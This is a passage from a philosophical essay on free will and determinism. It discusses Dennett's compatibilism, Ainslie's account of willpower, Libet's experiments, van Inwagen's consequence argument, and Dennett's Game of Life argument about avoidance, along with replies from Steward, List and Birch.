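The agent learns nothing new about the rewards between day 0 and day 9. But an agent that acts on its current preference on day 10 will take the 50 points, and it will do so every time the offer is repeated, even if it starts out preferring the 100 each time.

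Suppose the agent also has a log of its own preferences and choices, and a rule for using it. If the log shows that it regularly starts out preferring one option but ends up taking another, the rule requires it to remove the second option while it still prefers the first. So on day 0 it instructs the paymaster to pay nothing before day 15. On day 9 it would still rather have the 50 points, but it cannot get them, and on day 15 it receives 100.

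The agent has to bind itself before day 6, because after that it no longer wants to. On day 0, it prefers any amount above about 73 points on day 15 to 50 points on day 10, so it would give up as many as 27 of the 100 points to make sure of the rest.

This agent is deterministic. Anyone who knew its program and its log could predict everything it does, and it would do the same things if the episode ran again from the same state. Yet it earns twice as many points as an equally impatient agent without a log. A deterministic mechanism can therefore collect information about its own choices and use it to change its results, as Dennett's argument requires.

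The example is limited because the agent changed its circumstances but not its preferences, like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. It is also unclear why the agent's preference on day 0 should have more authority than its preference on day 9. The earlier preference seems obviously better here because 100 is more than 50, but someone with an eating disorder might use the same technique to keep herself from eating. Self-binding makes an agent better at carrying out its earlier plans, whether or not those plans are good. No one would blame this program, because it cannot take in a reason for choosing differently.

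### Changing the preference itself

Ainslie describes a method that comes closer to self-modification. Suppose the same offer returns every ten days, and on day 8 the agent treats its present choice as a sign of how it will choose the next four times. For this choice alone, the 50 points are worth 16.7 on day 8 and the 100 points only 12.5. But over all five choices, the smaller rewards add up to 25.4 and the larger ones to 26.3. The agent now prefers to wait, although it is just as impatient as before and still has both options.

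The agent prefers to wait only if it expects to keep waiting in future, which is how Ainslie explains willpower. One piece of chocolate will not make a dieter noticeably heavier, but by eating it she could lose her confidence that she will keep to the diet, and with it the prospect of all the benefits. Her prediction about herself therefore helps cause what she does, which in turn changes the prediction. The method is weaker when the temptation is near. By day 9, the agent would prefer to wait only if it saw its choice as deciding seventeen choices in a row.

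Some experiments support this. Students choosing between amounts of money or pizza were more patient when they chose for a whole series at once, and so were rats choosing between amounts of sugar water. In another experiment, smokers became more patient when the experimenters merely suggested that a present choice predicted later ones, while non-smokers, who were more patient to begin with, did not change.

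Ainslie argues that small changes in a person's prediction can alter what she chooses, so she often cannot tell in advance what she will do, and that this accounts for the experience of free will. He suggests that such choices are the "self-forming actions" Kane was looking for, but Kane could not accept this, because the choices are fully determined.

Some economists doubt the evidence that humans discount hyperbolically. Harrison and Lau, in *Is the evidence for hyperbolic discounting in humans just an experimental artefact?*, argue that subjects may prefer early payment because they do not trust the experimenter to pay later. Ainslie (2005), in *A bazaar of opinions mostly fit within picoeconomics*, calls the evidence overwhelming. If Harrison and Lau are right, Ainslie's explanation of human willpower is in doubt, but the example still works, because it requires only that an agent could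 discount this way and correct for it.

### Freedom as an achievement

If free will consists of abilities like these, it is something people develop. Dennett writes, "Infants don't have free will; normal adults do." An infant has wants and feelings and learns very quickly, but she keeps no record of her past judgements and cannot yet ask whether she should stop wanting something. She acquires these abilities along with language, largely through other people's questions. They ask her why she hit her brother, for example, and she eventually learns to ask herself such questions.

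This process has no sharp end point. Dennett compares it with the evolution of mammals from reptiles. No reptile mother had a mammal child, yet reptiles and mammals are clearly different. Societies still need boundaries, such as a minimum driving age, and these are partly arbitrary. In the *Reason* interview, Dennett describes the moment when parents must let go and tell a child, in effect, that she is now her own authority. Some people never reach this stage, and for others it is hard to say whether they have.

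Adults also differ in self-control, and the same adult has less of it on a bad day. Harris asks where the freedom is when one of two conflicting desires "inexplicably" wins, as when someone who wants to give up smoking lights another cigarette. Dennett answers that the outcome is often explicable, and that people improve their self-control by learning through trial and error what makes them give in and finding ways around it. He concludes that our freedom is in many cases "an achievement, for which we are partly responsible".

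Dennett holds that people can change their desires only so far. We cannot help wanting food, comfort, love and freedom from pain, and someone who managed to stop wanting them would be ill. He therefore rejects the view that people are free only if they have chosen all their desires. When we revise some of our desires, we always rely on others we already have.

The word "achievement" may suggest more credit than Dennett intends. A child whose parents never asked her for reasons has had less chance to learn to give them. Dennett accepts that luck plays a large part, but he maintains that skill does too.

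### How much of this must be conscious?

In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett argued that most of the abilities he discusses, even sophisticated communication, can work without conscious thought. The one exception was deliberately changing one's own desires, which he thought requires "a dialogue with oneself".

Individual actions need much less to be free. When somebody hands you something, you say "thank you" out of habit, unaware of what in your brain produced the words. Dennett counts this as a free action, because you would have overridden the habit if you'd had a reason to.

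Some scientists think experiments have ruled out even this much. In 1983 the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked five people to make a small hand movement whenever they felt like it, in series of forty. The subjects watched a spot that went round a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and after each movement they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on their scalps recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements.

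When Libet's subjects had not planned their movements, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement on average. They dated the urge to move to only about 200 milliseconds before it, so the brain activity came first by about 350 milliseconds. When they had planned some of the movements in advance, the readiness potential began about a second before they moved. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision. Morris notes that philosophers disagree about what to conclude. *Fear of Mechanism*, a compatibilist critique, argues that unconscious preparation before a conscious act is unsurprising, since on a materialist view conscious decisions must have physical causes.

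In *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom* (2017), Dennett replies to Libet by pointing to conscious decisions made before the half-second that Libet measured. He describes a factory worker who handcuffs herself to safety levers that jerk her hands out of a punch press in time. She made one conscious decision, perhaps weeks ago, and it still protects her hands without further thought. Libet's subjects likewise decided consciously to follow the instructions and left it to some process in their brains to pick the moment. Dennett says they moved intentionally, although they were unaware of what set off each movement.

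He also thinks Libet's interpretation relies on too small a picture of the self. If you identify yourself with a conscious witness, whatever your brain does beforehand seems to happen to you. "If you make yourself really small, you can externalize virtually everything," he wrote in *Elbow Room*. In his view, the processes that prepare the movement are part of you.

Later researchers have questioned whether the readiness potential reflects a decision. In 2010 Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller had people decide, on hearing a tone, whether to move, and the brain activity before the decision was no stronger when they went on to move. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that brain activity is always drifting up and down, and that people with no reason to move at a particular moment tend to move when a random upswing carries that activity over a threshold. Averaging many recordings aligned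 by the time of movement would then show a gradual rise, even though no decision was made when the rise began. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues found the usual readiness potential before arbitrary choices, but little or none before consequential choices about which charity would receive a donation.

These studies undermine the claim that the brain has already decided to act half a second before we know about it. But they do not show that consciousness starts our actions. On Schurger's model, an unconscious fluctuation still helps determine when Libet's subjects move. Dennett can accept this because on his account the important conscious decisions come earlier, when people adopt the policies that later guide them.

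In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, up to ten seconds ahead, and were right about 60 per cent of the time. Dennett concluded that you should not play rock-paper-scissors with Soon for high stakes while your head is in a scanner.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner raises a more serious difficulty for self-monitoring. He argues that we feel we have willed an action when a thought that matches it comes just before it and no other cause is obvious. On this view, the feeling is the mind's interpretation of itself and does not reveal how the action came about. If so, people can be wrong about why they did something, and someone who misjudges her motives may try to correct the wrong fault. But not all self-monitoring depends on introspection. The agent in the worked example recorded only what it preferred and what it chose, and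 a smoker can count her cigarettes without knowing why she smokes them.

Dennett's account would be seriously weakened if conscious reflection never changed what people did later. An experiment on spontaneous hand movements cannot test whether it does, because researchers would have to follow people for weeks or months after they resolved to change and compare them with people who had made no such resolution.

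## Whether a determined agent could have done otherwise

The impatient agent with a log would do the same things if its episode ran again from the same state. In a deterministic world, this is true of people too. Suppose Jane, after much hesitation, tells the truth. While she hesitated, she believed she could instead go on deceiving everyone. Van Inwagen has given the best-known argument that she was wrong if determinism is true.

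### The consequence argument

In *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975), van Inwagen argued that if determinism is true, we cannot act otherwise than we do. His book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) contains three formal versions of the argument. All three start from the premise that, under determinism, our acts would be consequences of the remote past and the laws of nature, and conclude that our acts would be no more up to us than the past and the laws are.

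The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one version line by line. "N*p*" means that *p* is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*. *H* describes the whole state of the world at some moment before there were people, *L* states all the laws of nature, and *P* is any truth, such as "Jane tells all". The box □ means "it is logically necessary that", and the arrow means "if … then". The argument uses two rules:

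- *Alpha*: if *p* is logically necessary, nobody has a choice about *p*.
- *Beta*: if nobody has a choice about *p*, and nobody has a choice about whether *q* is true if *p* is, then nobody has a choice about *q*.

It then runs as follows:

1. □((*H* & *L*) → *P*). This is what determinism means.
2. □(*H* → (*L* → *P*)). This rearranges line 1.
3. N(*H* → (*L* → *P*)), from line 2 by Alpha.
4. N*H*, because nobody has a choice about the remote past.
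5. N(*L* → *P*), from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. N*L*, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. N*P*, from lines 5 and 6 by Beta.

So nobody, including Jane, ever had a choice about whether she would tell all. Alpha is uncontroversial, and most of the dispute has been about Beta, which seems right in ordinary cases. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether an exploding sun would end life on Earth, then nobody has a choice about whether life ends in that way.

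In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to Beta. Nobody tosses a certain fair coin, though somebody could have. Nobody has a choice about its not landing heads, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. But somebody did have a choice about whether it landed neither way, because she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted that this refutes Beta and repaired the argument by redefining N, so that N*p* means that *p* is true and nobody can do anything such that, if she did it, *p* might be false. Somebody could have tossed the coin, and then it might have landed heads, so the counterexample no longer applies. The premises about the past and the laws still look plausible on this reading.

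### Which step Dennett rejects

In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett discusses an informal version of the argument that determinism rules out free will, using the example of whether I go or stay. If determinism is true, the laws and the distant past completely fix which I do. Neither the laws nor the past is up to me. My going or staying is therefore not up to me either, and an action that is not up to me is not free.

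Dennett accepts that the distant past is not up to him. He says the Consequence Argument makes the same error as a "proof" that there are no mammals, which assumes that every mammal has a mammal mother. He thinks his choice can be up to him because it comes from recent choices of his that were up to him, even though the chain goes back to events that were not. Vallicella, in *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism*, finds no fault in the argument's logic and asks which premise Dennett thinks is false.

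The argument does have a gap, because it moves from "circumstances that are not up to me fix my action" to "my action is not up to me" without a premise saying that the second follows from the first. Dennett rejects this missing premise, which corresponds to Beta in the formal version. However, the comparison with mammals gives him little reason to reject it. The mammal proof goes back one mother at a time, so a gradual change can defeat it. The consequence argument goes from the remote past to the present in one inference, so it doesn't matter how gradually Jane became a person in between.

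A better reason would have to come from an account of what it means to say that someone could have done something. Dennett worked on such an account with Christopher Taylor, but he had already argued in *Elbow Room* that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. If that is right, van Inwagen's conclusion does not threaten responsibility, even if it is true.

### Luther's "I can do no other"

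When the Church's authorities asked Martin Luther to renounce his criticisms, he refused and is supposed to have said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett argued that even if Luther's conscience really had made it impossible for him to recant, he would still have been responsible for his stand, and that Luther was not trying to excuse himself. Dennett also hoped that nobody could get him to torture an innocent person by offering him a thousand dollars, and he did not think this inability made his refusal any less his own.

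Both examples are of admirable refusals. "I couldn't help it" sounds much more like an excuse when a thief says it. Dennett can explain the difference by asking why Luther and the thief could each do nothing else. If the thief would have stolen whatever anyone said to him, even with a policeman watching, he could not respond to reasons. Luther refused because of his reasons. So the same words may describe a failure of self-control in one person and an exercise of it in another.

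In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List says he thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. On this view, Luther had a real choice and firmly rejected one of the options. This seems a better description of the historical Luther. But Dennett could imagine a Luther whose conscience was so firm that no argument or threat would have moved him, and it is hard to believe that this man would be less responsible than one who wavered.

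Van Inwagen replied to Dennett in 1984, and he still defends a principle that Luther's case does not refute. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, published in 2025, he holds that a person is responsible for something only if she could have acted otherwise at some time, though not necessarily at the moment of the act. Perhaps Luther could not have recanted when the time came, but he may have had other options years earlier, when he made the choices that formed his conscience. If the consequence argument is sound and determinism is true, neither Luther nor anyone else could ever have acted otherwise.

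Dennett has to reject this weaker principle too, or else show that determined agents do have such occasions. Someone who rejects it might imagine a woman whose parents brought her up so well that her honesty was never in doubt. If her biographer proved that she could never have become a liar, even as a child, most of us would not think less of her honesty. Van Inwagen could answer that we also admire people for their looks, and nobody is responsible for those. The woman's honesty differs from good looks because she can give reasons for it and would lie if lying were right. The two sides disagree about whether that difference is enough for responsibility, so the example alone cannot settle the matter.

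### Narrow and broad possibility

In "Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?" (2010), a revision of their 2002 paper "Who's Afraid of Determinism?", Taylor and Dennett trace incompatibilism to two "deeply confused" theses about possibility and causation. One is that in a deterministic universe nobody can ever truly say "I could have done otherwise".

Their main example comes from a footnote by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who misses a very short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. He says that he is talking about "conditions as they precisely were". He does not mean that he would have holed it if conditions had been different, or if he had tried, since he did try. But he adds that further experiments may confirm his belief that he could have done it that time.

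Dennett points out that no experiment could confirm that someone could have done otherwise in exactly the same conditions. Austin might line up ten putts on the same green and hole nine of them, which would satisfy almost everybody that he could have holed the putt he missed earlier. But the conditions would be a little different each time. The sun would be lower, the grass drier, and Austin older and perhaps more relaxed. Dennett thinks these differences make the experiment informative. An ability has to hold up when conditions vary, so repeating the putt in identical conditions would not test it.

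In Taylor and Dennett's terms, Austin claims to be using the *narrow* method, which holds every detail of the situation fixed and asks what could follow. But his talk of experiments makes sense only on the *broad* method, which asks what happens in a range of closely similar situations. Determinism implies that exactly one thing is possible in the narrow sense, but more than one may be possible in the broad sense, because similar situations may turn out differently.

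Suppose I am driving at 60 miles per hour and you ask whether my car can do 80. I say yes, though I would have to press harder on the accelerator. It can also do 40. If you replayed this moment exactly, the car would do 60 every time, but nobody concludes that it can only do 60. The narrow method considers only these exact conditions, so it implies that a determined car can do only what it is doing. It also implies that a champion golfer who misses a six-inch putt was no more able to hole it than someone who has never held a club. That may be true in the narrow sense, but it doesn't help anyone choose a car or a golfer.

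The broad method needs a limit on which situations count as similar. If we include situations in which I grew up in Beijing, then I could have answered you in Chinese. To find out what I can do now, we have to hold my present skills fixed and vary things like the weather, my mood and my reasons for trying. Taylor and Dennett speak of a cluster of nearby possible worlds, but give no exact rule for which worlds belong to it. This is a weakness in hard cases. A man terrified of lifts might get into one if his child were trapped inside, and whether he could have got into one yesterday depends on whether we count that situation as similar enough. But the ordinary word "can" seems to be vague too, and most cases are much clearer than his.

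### Two chess programs

Taylor and Dennett illustrate the broad method with a computer that represents a deterministic universe. It runs two chess programs, and a supervising program makes them play each other repeatedly. When a chess program has no clear reason to prefer one move, it uses a "random" number generator. The generator is deterministic, but it is in a different state each time, so the games differ. According to a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, the computer would play exactly the same varied series of games if you switched it off and restarted it from cold.

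You would learn very little about the programs by watching one game replayed a thousand times, because if A won, it would be the same win each time. If A wins 700 of a thousand different games, that is good evidence that A is the stronger program. Looking through those games, you may also see why. Perhaps A plays endgames well and B handles its bishops badly.

Suppose that A lost game 12, and that it would have won if it had castled on move 20. On the narrow method, A could not have castled, because the program, the position and the state of the number generator together determined a different move. On the broad method, we put A in the same position with other numbers from the generator, or in slightly different positions. If it often castles, then it could have castled in game 12. If B's programmer forgot to include castling, B will never castle, however we vary the situation.

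The narrow method gives the same result for both programs in any game where neither castles. The broad method distinguishes them, which matters to anyone trying to improve them. B needs new code, while A may need only a better way of judging when its king is in danger. So it is true and useful to say that A could have castled, even though the computer would play game 12 the same way every time.

Taylor and Dennett conclude that indeterminism would add no worthwhile possibilities, opportunities or competences. Information Philosopher objects that a computer with a quantum source of random numbers would not repeat its games after a restart. That is correct, but the randomness would not make either program play better, and program A would still win about 700 games in a thousand. Taylor and Dennett's conclusion therefore seems right about competence. A libertarian may reply that she wanted indeterminism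 to leave people's choices open, not to make them more competent.

### "Logic 101"

In an appendix, Taylor and Dennett apply this approach to the consequence argument. They attack a version with the premise that if you have the power to cause one thing, and that thing cannot happen without a second, then you have the power to cause the second. On this version, if Jane had the power to cause herself to stay silent, she would have the power to make the laws or the description of the remote past false, which is absurd.

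Taylor and Dennett deny that an agent with the power to act otherwise must also have the power to change the distant past or the laws of nature. They argue that people confuse what is sufficient for an event with what is necessary for it. Under determinism, the state of the universe just after the Big Bang was sufficient for Kennedy's assassination. But the assassination could have happened even if that state had been a little different, so citing it does not tell us who was to blame. They say that causing an event is above all doing something without which it would not have happened. Roughly, then, they hold that an agent has the power to cause an event if, in some cluster of nearby worlds, the event happens only if the agent performs a certain action.

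Under this definition, the power to cause one thing does not transfer to everything that thing entails. Suppose that in nearby worlds Jane's kettle boils at noon only if she switches it on. She then has the power to cause her kettle to boil at noon. If her kettle boils at noon, then a kettle boils somewhere at noon. But somebody's kettle would boil at noon whatever Jane did, so she does not have the power to cause that. In the same way, she might have the power to cause her own silence without having the power to make the laws false. Taylor and Dennett consider it an elementary logical mistake to assume that the power transfers.

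Gustafsson (2020), in *Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument*, replies that present-day incompatibilists do not use this transfer rule. They can use one that transfers no powers and only concerns what would be true if somebody used the powers she has. If Jane can do something such that her kettle would boil, then she can do something such that some kettle would boil. This is plainly true, even on Taylor and Dennett's definition. By the same rule, if she can do something such that she would stay silent, she can do something such that either the past or the laws would have been different. Gustafsson adds two premises, that nobody can do anything such that the remote past might have been different if she did it, and that nobody can do anything such that the laws would be false if she did it. It follows that Jane could not have stayed silent.

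Gustafsson is right that the appendix does not refute this version. A compatibilist has to deny one of the two premises, and the philosopher David Lewis showed how in 1981. Suppose determinism is true and Lewis has just put his hand on his desk. If he had raised it instead, the remote past would have been the same and some law would have been broken. But raising his hand would not itself have broken the law or caused anything that did. Lewis accepts that he is able to do something such that, if he did it, a law would have been broken, but he denies that he is able to break a law, which would be an incredible power.

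The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that even the ability Lewis accepts is hard to believe in, since we naturally think we can do only what the past and the laws allow. The example of the car makes it easier to believe in. In a deterministic world, if the car had been doing 40 at this moment, either the past or the laws would have been different. If that showed that the car cannot do 40, nothing could ever do anything except what it actually does. A compatibilist can reasonably say that we don't use "can" in this sense for cars or golfers, but an incompatibilist will say that we still need this sense for Jane.

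### Abilities and occasions

The broad method shows that Austin is good at short putts, but he was complaining about one particular putt. A person may have a general ability and be unable to use it on a given occasion. A pianist in a prison cell, for example, still knows how to play but cannot play tonight. An incompatibilist can accept everything Taylor and Dennett say about abilities and still object that determinism puts all of us in the pianist's position. We keep our general abilities, but on each occasion we can use them only as we actually do. This objection seems central, since we blame Jane for a particular lie and not for her general abilities. A reader's comment on Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010) similarly complains that the argument is like saying the golfer could have holed the putt if the grass had been at a different angle.

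A Dennettian can answer that the broad method also applies to particular occasions. If we keep the pianist in her cell and vary how much she wants to play, she never plays, whereas at home beside her piano she plays whenever she wants to. So the method distinguishes an occasion when she cannot play from one when she could play but doesn't. If Jane was not ill, under threat or ignorant of the truth when she lied, and would have told the truth given slightly stronger reasons to, then she could have told it on that occasion.

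The incompatibilist will ask why the cell should stay fixed while Jane's reasons vary, when both were part of the occasion. Van Inwagen thinks everything in the past should stay fixed. In *Ginet's Principle*, Van Inwagen (2025) defends the principle that "our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past", which he names after the philosopher Carl Ginet. Jane cannot now change her childhood or what she thought a minute ago, so it seems that whatever she can do must continue the past she has.

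Dennett's main reply is that judging whether somebody has free will means assessing an ability, and "you can't assess any ability by 'replaying the tape'". This is a good argument against using the narrow sense in a court or a school, where people need evidence. But the narrow sense could still be relevant, because desert might depend on something that nobody can test.

Philosophical Disquisitions offers a stronger argument based on the problem of luck that Kane's businesswoman raises. If Jane might have told the truth in exactly the same conditions, nothing in her character or reasons would explain why she lied instead, so the extra possibility gives us nothing to praise or blame her for.

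Luck is a problem for Dennett too. Suppose that Jane would tell the truth in 90 of 100 nearby variations, but the actual situation was one of the ten in which she lies. The broad method correctly implies that she could have told the truth, which is why her friend is disappointed. But something small that she did not choose, such as a bad night's sleep, may have made the difference. The method shows that the lie was a lapse by a capable person, but we need a further argument to show that she deserves blame for it.

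### Open at one level and closed at another

List accepts that free will requires alternative possibilities, and he tries to show that determined agents have more than general abilities. He starts from the fact that we can describe the same system in fine or coarse detail. A brain has an exact physical state, down to its particles. It also realises a psychological state, which we describe in terms of beliefs, desires and actions. The physical state fixes the psychological state, but many different physical states can realise the same psychological state.

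Suppose that there are only four possible physical states of Jane and her surroundings at noon, and that each leads by strict law to one state an hour later:

| Physical state at noon | Jane at noon | Physical state at one o'clock | Jane at one o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hesitating | 5 | tells all |
| 2 | hesitating | 6 | stays silent |
| 3 | resolved to tell | 7 | tells all |
| 4 | resolved to tell | 8 | tells all |

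Each physical state has only one successor, so someone who knows the physical state at noon can work out what will happen. Knowing only that Jane is hesitating is not enough, because she could be in state 1, which leads to her telling all, or state 2, which leads to her silence. Even a complete account of the world in terms of what people think and do would contain no law that takes Jane from hesitating to telling all. At that level of description the system is indeterministic, although its physical details are deterministic.

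List holds that the "can" in "Jane can stay silent" belongs to the level at which we describe agents. When we explain what people do, we assume that they have several options, compare them in light of their goals and choose one. If this is the best explanation of Jane's behaviour, he argues, then she really has those options, regardless of what happens among the particles.

List improves on the broad method by specifying what to vary. His rule is to keep the agent's whole psychological history fixed and vary only the physical details underneath, so he can say that Jane, with exactly the thoughts and motives she had, could have stayed silent. But a description can easily allow several outcomes just because it leaves things out. If we say only that someone has flicked a coin, it may land heads or tails, though a coin has no options. List therefore relies heavily on the claim that we need to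 describe people as choosing. He does not say the same of a simple chess computer, because we can explain its moves just as well by a rule that takes each position to the next. The toy case also suggests that resolve can remove an agent's alternatives. If every physical state that could have realised Luther's state of mind led to his refusal, then by List's rule he could not have recanted. To say that he could have, List has to suppose that some of those states would have led him to recant.

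Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, objects that List's definition assumes what he needs to prove. List counts a future as open to an agent if it continues her past as described at the level of agents. An incompatibilist thinks that the physical past also limits the agent, and the definition rules this out from the start. Birch leaves undecided which futures are open to agents, and connects the agent and physical levels with the principle that a future is open to an agent only if it is also physically possible given the past.

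He can then rebuild the consequence argument across the two levels. Suppose that in the toy case the physical state at noon was state 1. Nobody has a choice about the earlier conditions that produced state 1, the law that takes it to state 5, or the fact that state 5 is one in which Jane tells all. So nobody, including Jane, has a choice about whether she tells all.

List has called such arguments a category mistake, because they mix talk of what agents can do with talk of physics. Birch replies that we mix them all the time. We can sensibly say that a doctor can try to contain a virus but cannot keep it from mutating. List also mixes the levels himself when he says that physical states fix psychological ones. Birch seems right, so List needs a better reason for rejecting the argument.

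Birch concedes that a compatibilist can escape by denying his connecting principle. She would then have to say that Jane was able to stay silent at noon even though the exact physical state of the world ruled it out. That sounds strange, but Dennett says the same of the car that is doing 60 and can do 40. The toy case makes the disagreement about Jane easier to state, but it doesn't settle whether to hold fixed only that she was hesitating, or also that she was in state 1.

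## Whether a determined future is inevitable

Dennett thought it was a mistake to equate determinism with inevitability, and he called breaking that habit one of his main aims. In his view, Jane's telling all would not be inevitable just because strict laws led to it from the exact state of the world at noon, though most people would say it was. His argument in *Freedom Evolves* uses a toy world simple enough for a reader to check everything that happens in it.

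### The Game of Life

The British mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life at the end of the 1960s, and a column by Martin Gardner in *Scientific American* made it famous in 1970. It has no players in the usual sense. It consists of a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and time advances in steps. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. One rule gives each cell's state at the next step:

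- If exactly two of its neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell will be on.
- In all other cases, the cell will be off.

The rule applies to all the cells at once and without chance, so a starting grid fixes every later grid. The Life world also has no hidden parts. Dennett (1991) remarks in *Real Patterns* that an observer who applies the rule can predict the next step with perfect accuracy, which nobody can do for our own world.

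Here are five cells (marked O) over four steps:

```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.O..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..O.     O.O.     ..O.     .O..     ..O.
OOO.     .OO.     O.O.     ..OO     ...O
....     .O..     .OO.     .OO.     .OOO
```

At step 0, the top cell and the bottom-left cell each have only one neighbour on, so they go off. Two cells that were off have exactly three neighbours on, so they come on. The other three cells have two or three neighbours on and stay on. By step 4, the original shape is back, one cell further down and one to the right. This pattern is called the *glider*. According to LifeWiki's *Glider*, Richard Guy spotted it in 1969, while Conway's group was working out the steps by hand, and called to the others that he had found a piece that was walking.

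Another pattern, the *eater*, has seven cells and never changes if nothing touches it. Bill Gosper found in 1971 that it can destroy a glider and recover within four steps, as LifeWiki's *Eater 1* reports. Here a glider arrives from the upper left:

```
step 0      step 1      step 2      step 3      step 4
..O.....    .O......    ..O.....    ........    ........
O.O.....    ..OO....    ...O....    ..O.....    ........
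.OO.....    .OOO....    .O......    ........    ........
....OO..    ...OOO..    .....O..    ....OO..    ....OO..
....O.O.    ....O.O.    ...OO.O.    ....O.O.    ....O.O.
......O.    ......O.    ......O.    ......O.    ......O.
......OO    ......OO    ......OO    ......OO    ......OO
```

At step 1, two cells between the glider and the eater turn on, forming a bridge, because each has three neighbours on, some in the glider and some in the eater. The area around the bridge is now overcrowded, so at step 2 the bridge and part of both patterns turn off. At step 3, the eater is back in shape, and all that remains of the glider is a single cell, which turns off because it has no neighbours.

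### Why people talk about gliders

The rule refers only to cells, and cells never move. Yet people who build things in the Life world, whom Dennett calls Life hackers, talk about objects that travel, collide and get in each other's way. They do so for a practical reason: a grid of a million cells by a million has 2 to the trillionth power possible starting patterns, so nobody could find an interesting one by trial and error. Hackers therefore design with gliders, eaters and other parts whose behaviour they know. Steward reprints a passage in which one of them explains that a glider must not hit the remains of an earlier reaction, that there is no room for an ordinary eater, and that luckily a different pair of objects will work.

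Thinking about objects also saves a lot of work. If nothing is in its way, a glider will be 100 cells further down and 100 further right after 400 steps, and this can be predicted without applying the rule to each cell. There is a small risk of error, because stray debris may hit the glider, so predictions at this level need a condition such as "provided nothing interferes".

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot. By that test gliders are real, even though there are only cells. Runestone Academy's *Realism* points out that a hurricane is likewise only a pattern of moving air, and that people do not keep the same cells throughout their lives. Much larger patterns also pass Dennett's test. In principle, hackers can build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and eaters. A version that also copies itself would take about ten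 trillion cells, and a screen showing it with one-millimetre cells would be three kilometres across. Such a computer could run a chess program, and an onlooker who guessed this could predict the next part of the pattern by working out the best move.

### The avoiders argument

Steward sets out Dennett's argument as follows, here slightly reworded:

1. In some deterministic worlds, there are avoiders avoiding harms.
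2. So in some deterministic worlds, avoiders avoid some things.
3. Whatever anyone avoids is avoidable, or "evitable".
4. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.
5. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

Dennett relies here on the origin of the word "inevitable", which means unavoidable.

The argument needs only one deterministic world with avoiders in it, so it does not depend on whether an eater really avoids anything. An eater does not detect the glider or get out of the way, and hackers decided where to put it. But a computer in the Life world could run a program that detects approaching gliders and moves a pattern out of their path. Scientific American's *Quantum Mechanics, Free Will and the Game of Life* quotes comments on Conway's invention in which Dennett said that deterministic rules can produce structures capable of "action" and "control". He also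 wanted such structures to evolve without a designer. He admitted that it is unknown whether that could happen in the Life world, because the world would have to be noisy enough for variation and quiet enough for the parts to keep working.

Dennett had an imaginary critic named Conrad raise the obvious objection, that real avoidance means changing something that was going to happen into something that does not happen. In the Life world, the starting grid and the rule determine what is going to happen, and no eater ever changes it.

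Dennett answers with the example of a baseball thrown at your face, which you see and duck. In one sense the ball was going to hit you, since it would have if you had stood still, but in another sense it was "never really going to", because light from the ball was going to set off your avoidance system. We ordinarily say that you avoided the ball, and determinism doesn't make that any less true.

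No world, deterministic or not, could meet Conrad's demand that people be able to change what is going to happen, all things considered. If an event does not happen, it was not going to happen, even if chance played a part. A libertarian can drop the demand, however, and require only that more than one future was open to Jane. The baseball reply does not show that this was so.

### Steward's two readings

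Steward accepts for the sake of argument that there are avoiders in the Life world. She mainly objects that Dennett's conclusion is ambiguous and that neither reading gives him what he wants.

If the evitable things in line 4 are the things that avoiders avoid, such as the ball's hitting your face, the argument is sound but does not refute the incompatibilist. Steward calls these things "fates". An incompatibilist who thinks that determinism makes everything inevitable means everything that *happens*, and the ball did not hit you. She can agree that you avoided being hit and still hold that your ducking was inevitable.

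The argument needs two more premises before it applies to your ducking. One is that whatever is avoidable could have happened. The other is that if an avoided fate could have happened, then what happened instead was not inevitable. With these premises, Dennett gets the result he wants, that the ball could have hit you and so your ducking was not inevitable. But he defined determinism as the thesis that only one future is physically possible, and in that future the ball doesn't hit you.

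He can escape the contradiction by using broad possibility, which asks what happens in closely similar situations. In some of these, you are looking the other way and the ball hits you. Steward replies that "inevitable" then becomes ambiguous too, since to call an event inevitable is roughly to say that nothing else was possible:

| Kind of possibility | Could the ball have hit you? | Was your ducking inevitable? |
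|---|---|---|
| Narrow | No | Yes |
| Broad | Yes | No |

Dennett is entitled to conclude that, in one sense of "inevitable," determinism does not make everything inevitable, but not that this holds in every sense. Once he has accepted that definition of determinism, it is easy to state the narrow sense in which everything is inevitable.

Dennett defends his view by asking, "Inevitable by whom?" The universe doesn't try to avoid anything, and some agents in deterministic worlds avoid things very well. Steward replies that a word's meaning can change from its original one. "Impossible" comes from a verb meaning "to be able", yet we can call an event impossible without thinking of any agent. We can also say that things in the Life world were bound to go as they did. She seems right. Two rocks on a lifeless planet may be bound to collide although nobody is there to avoid it.

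She adds that the broad sense may not comfort people who want to know what they could have done in the actual situation. This is the earlier worry about particular occasions, and the argument about avoiders adds nothing to Dennett's answer to it.

### Steward on "could"

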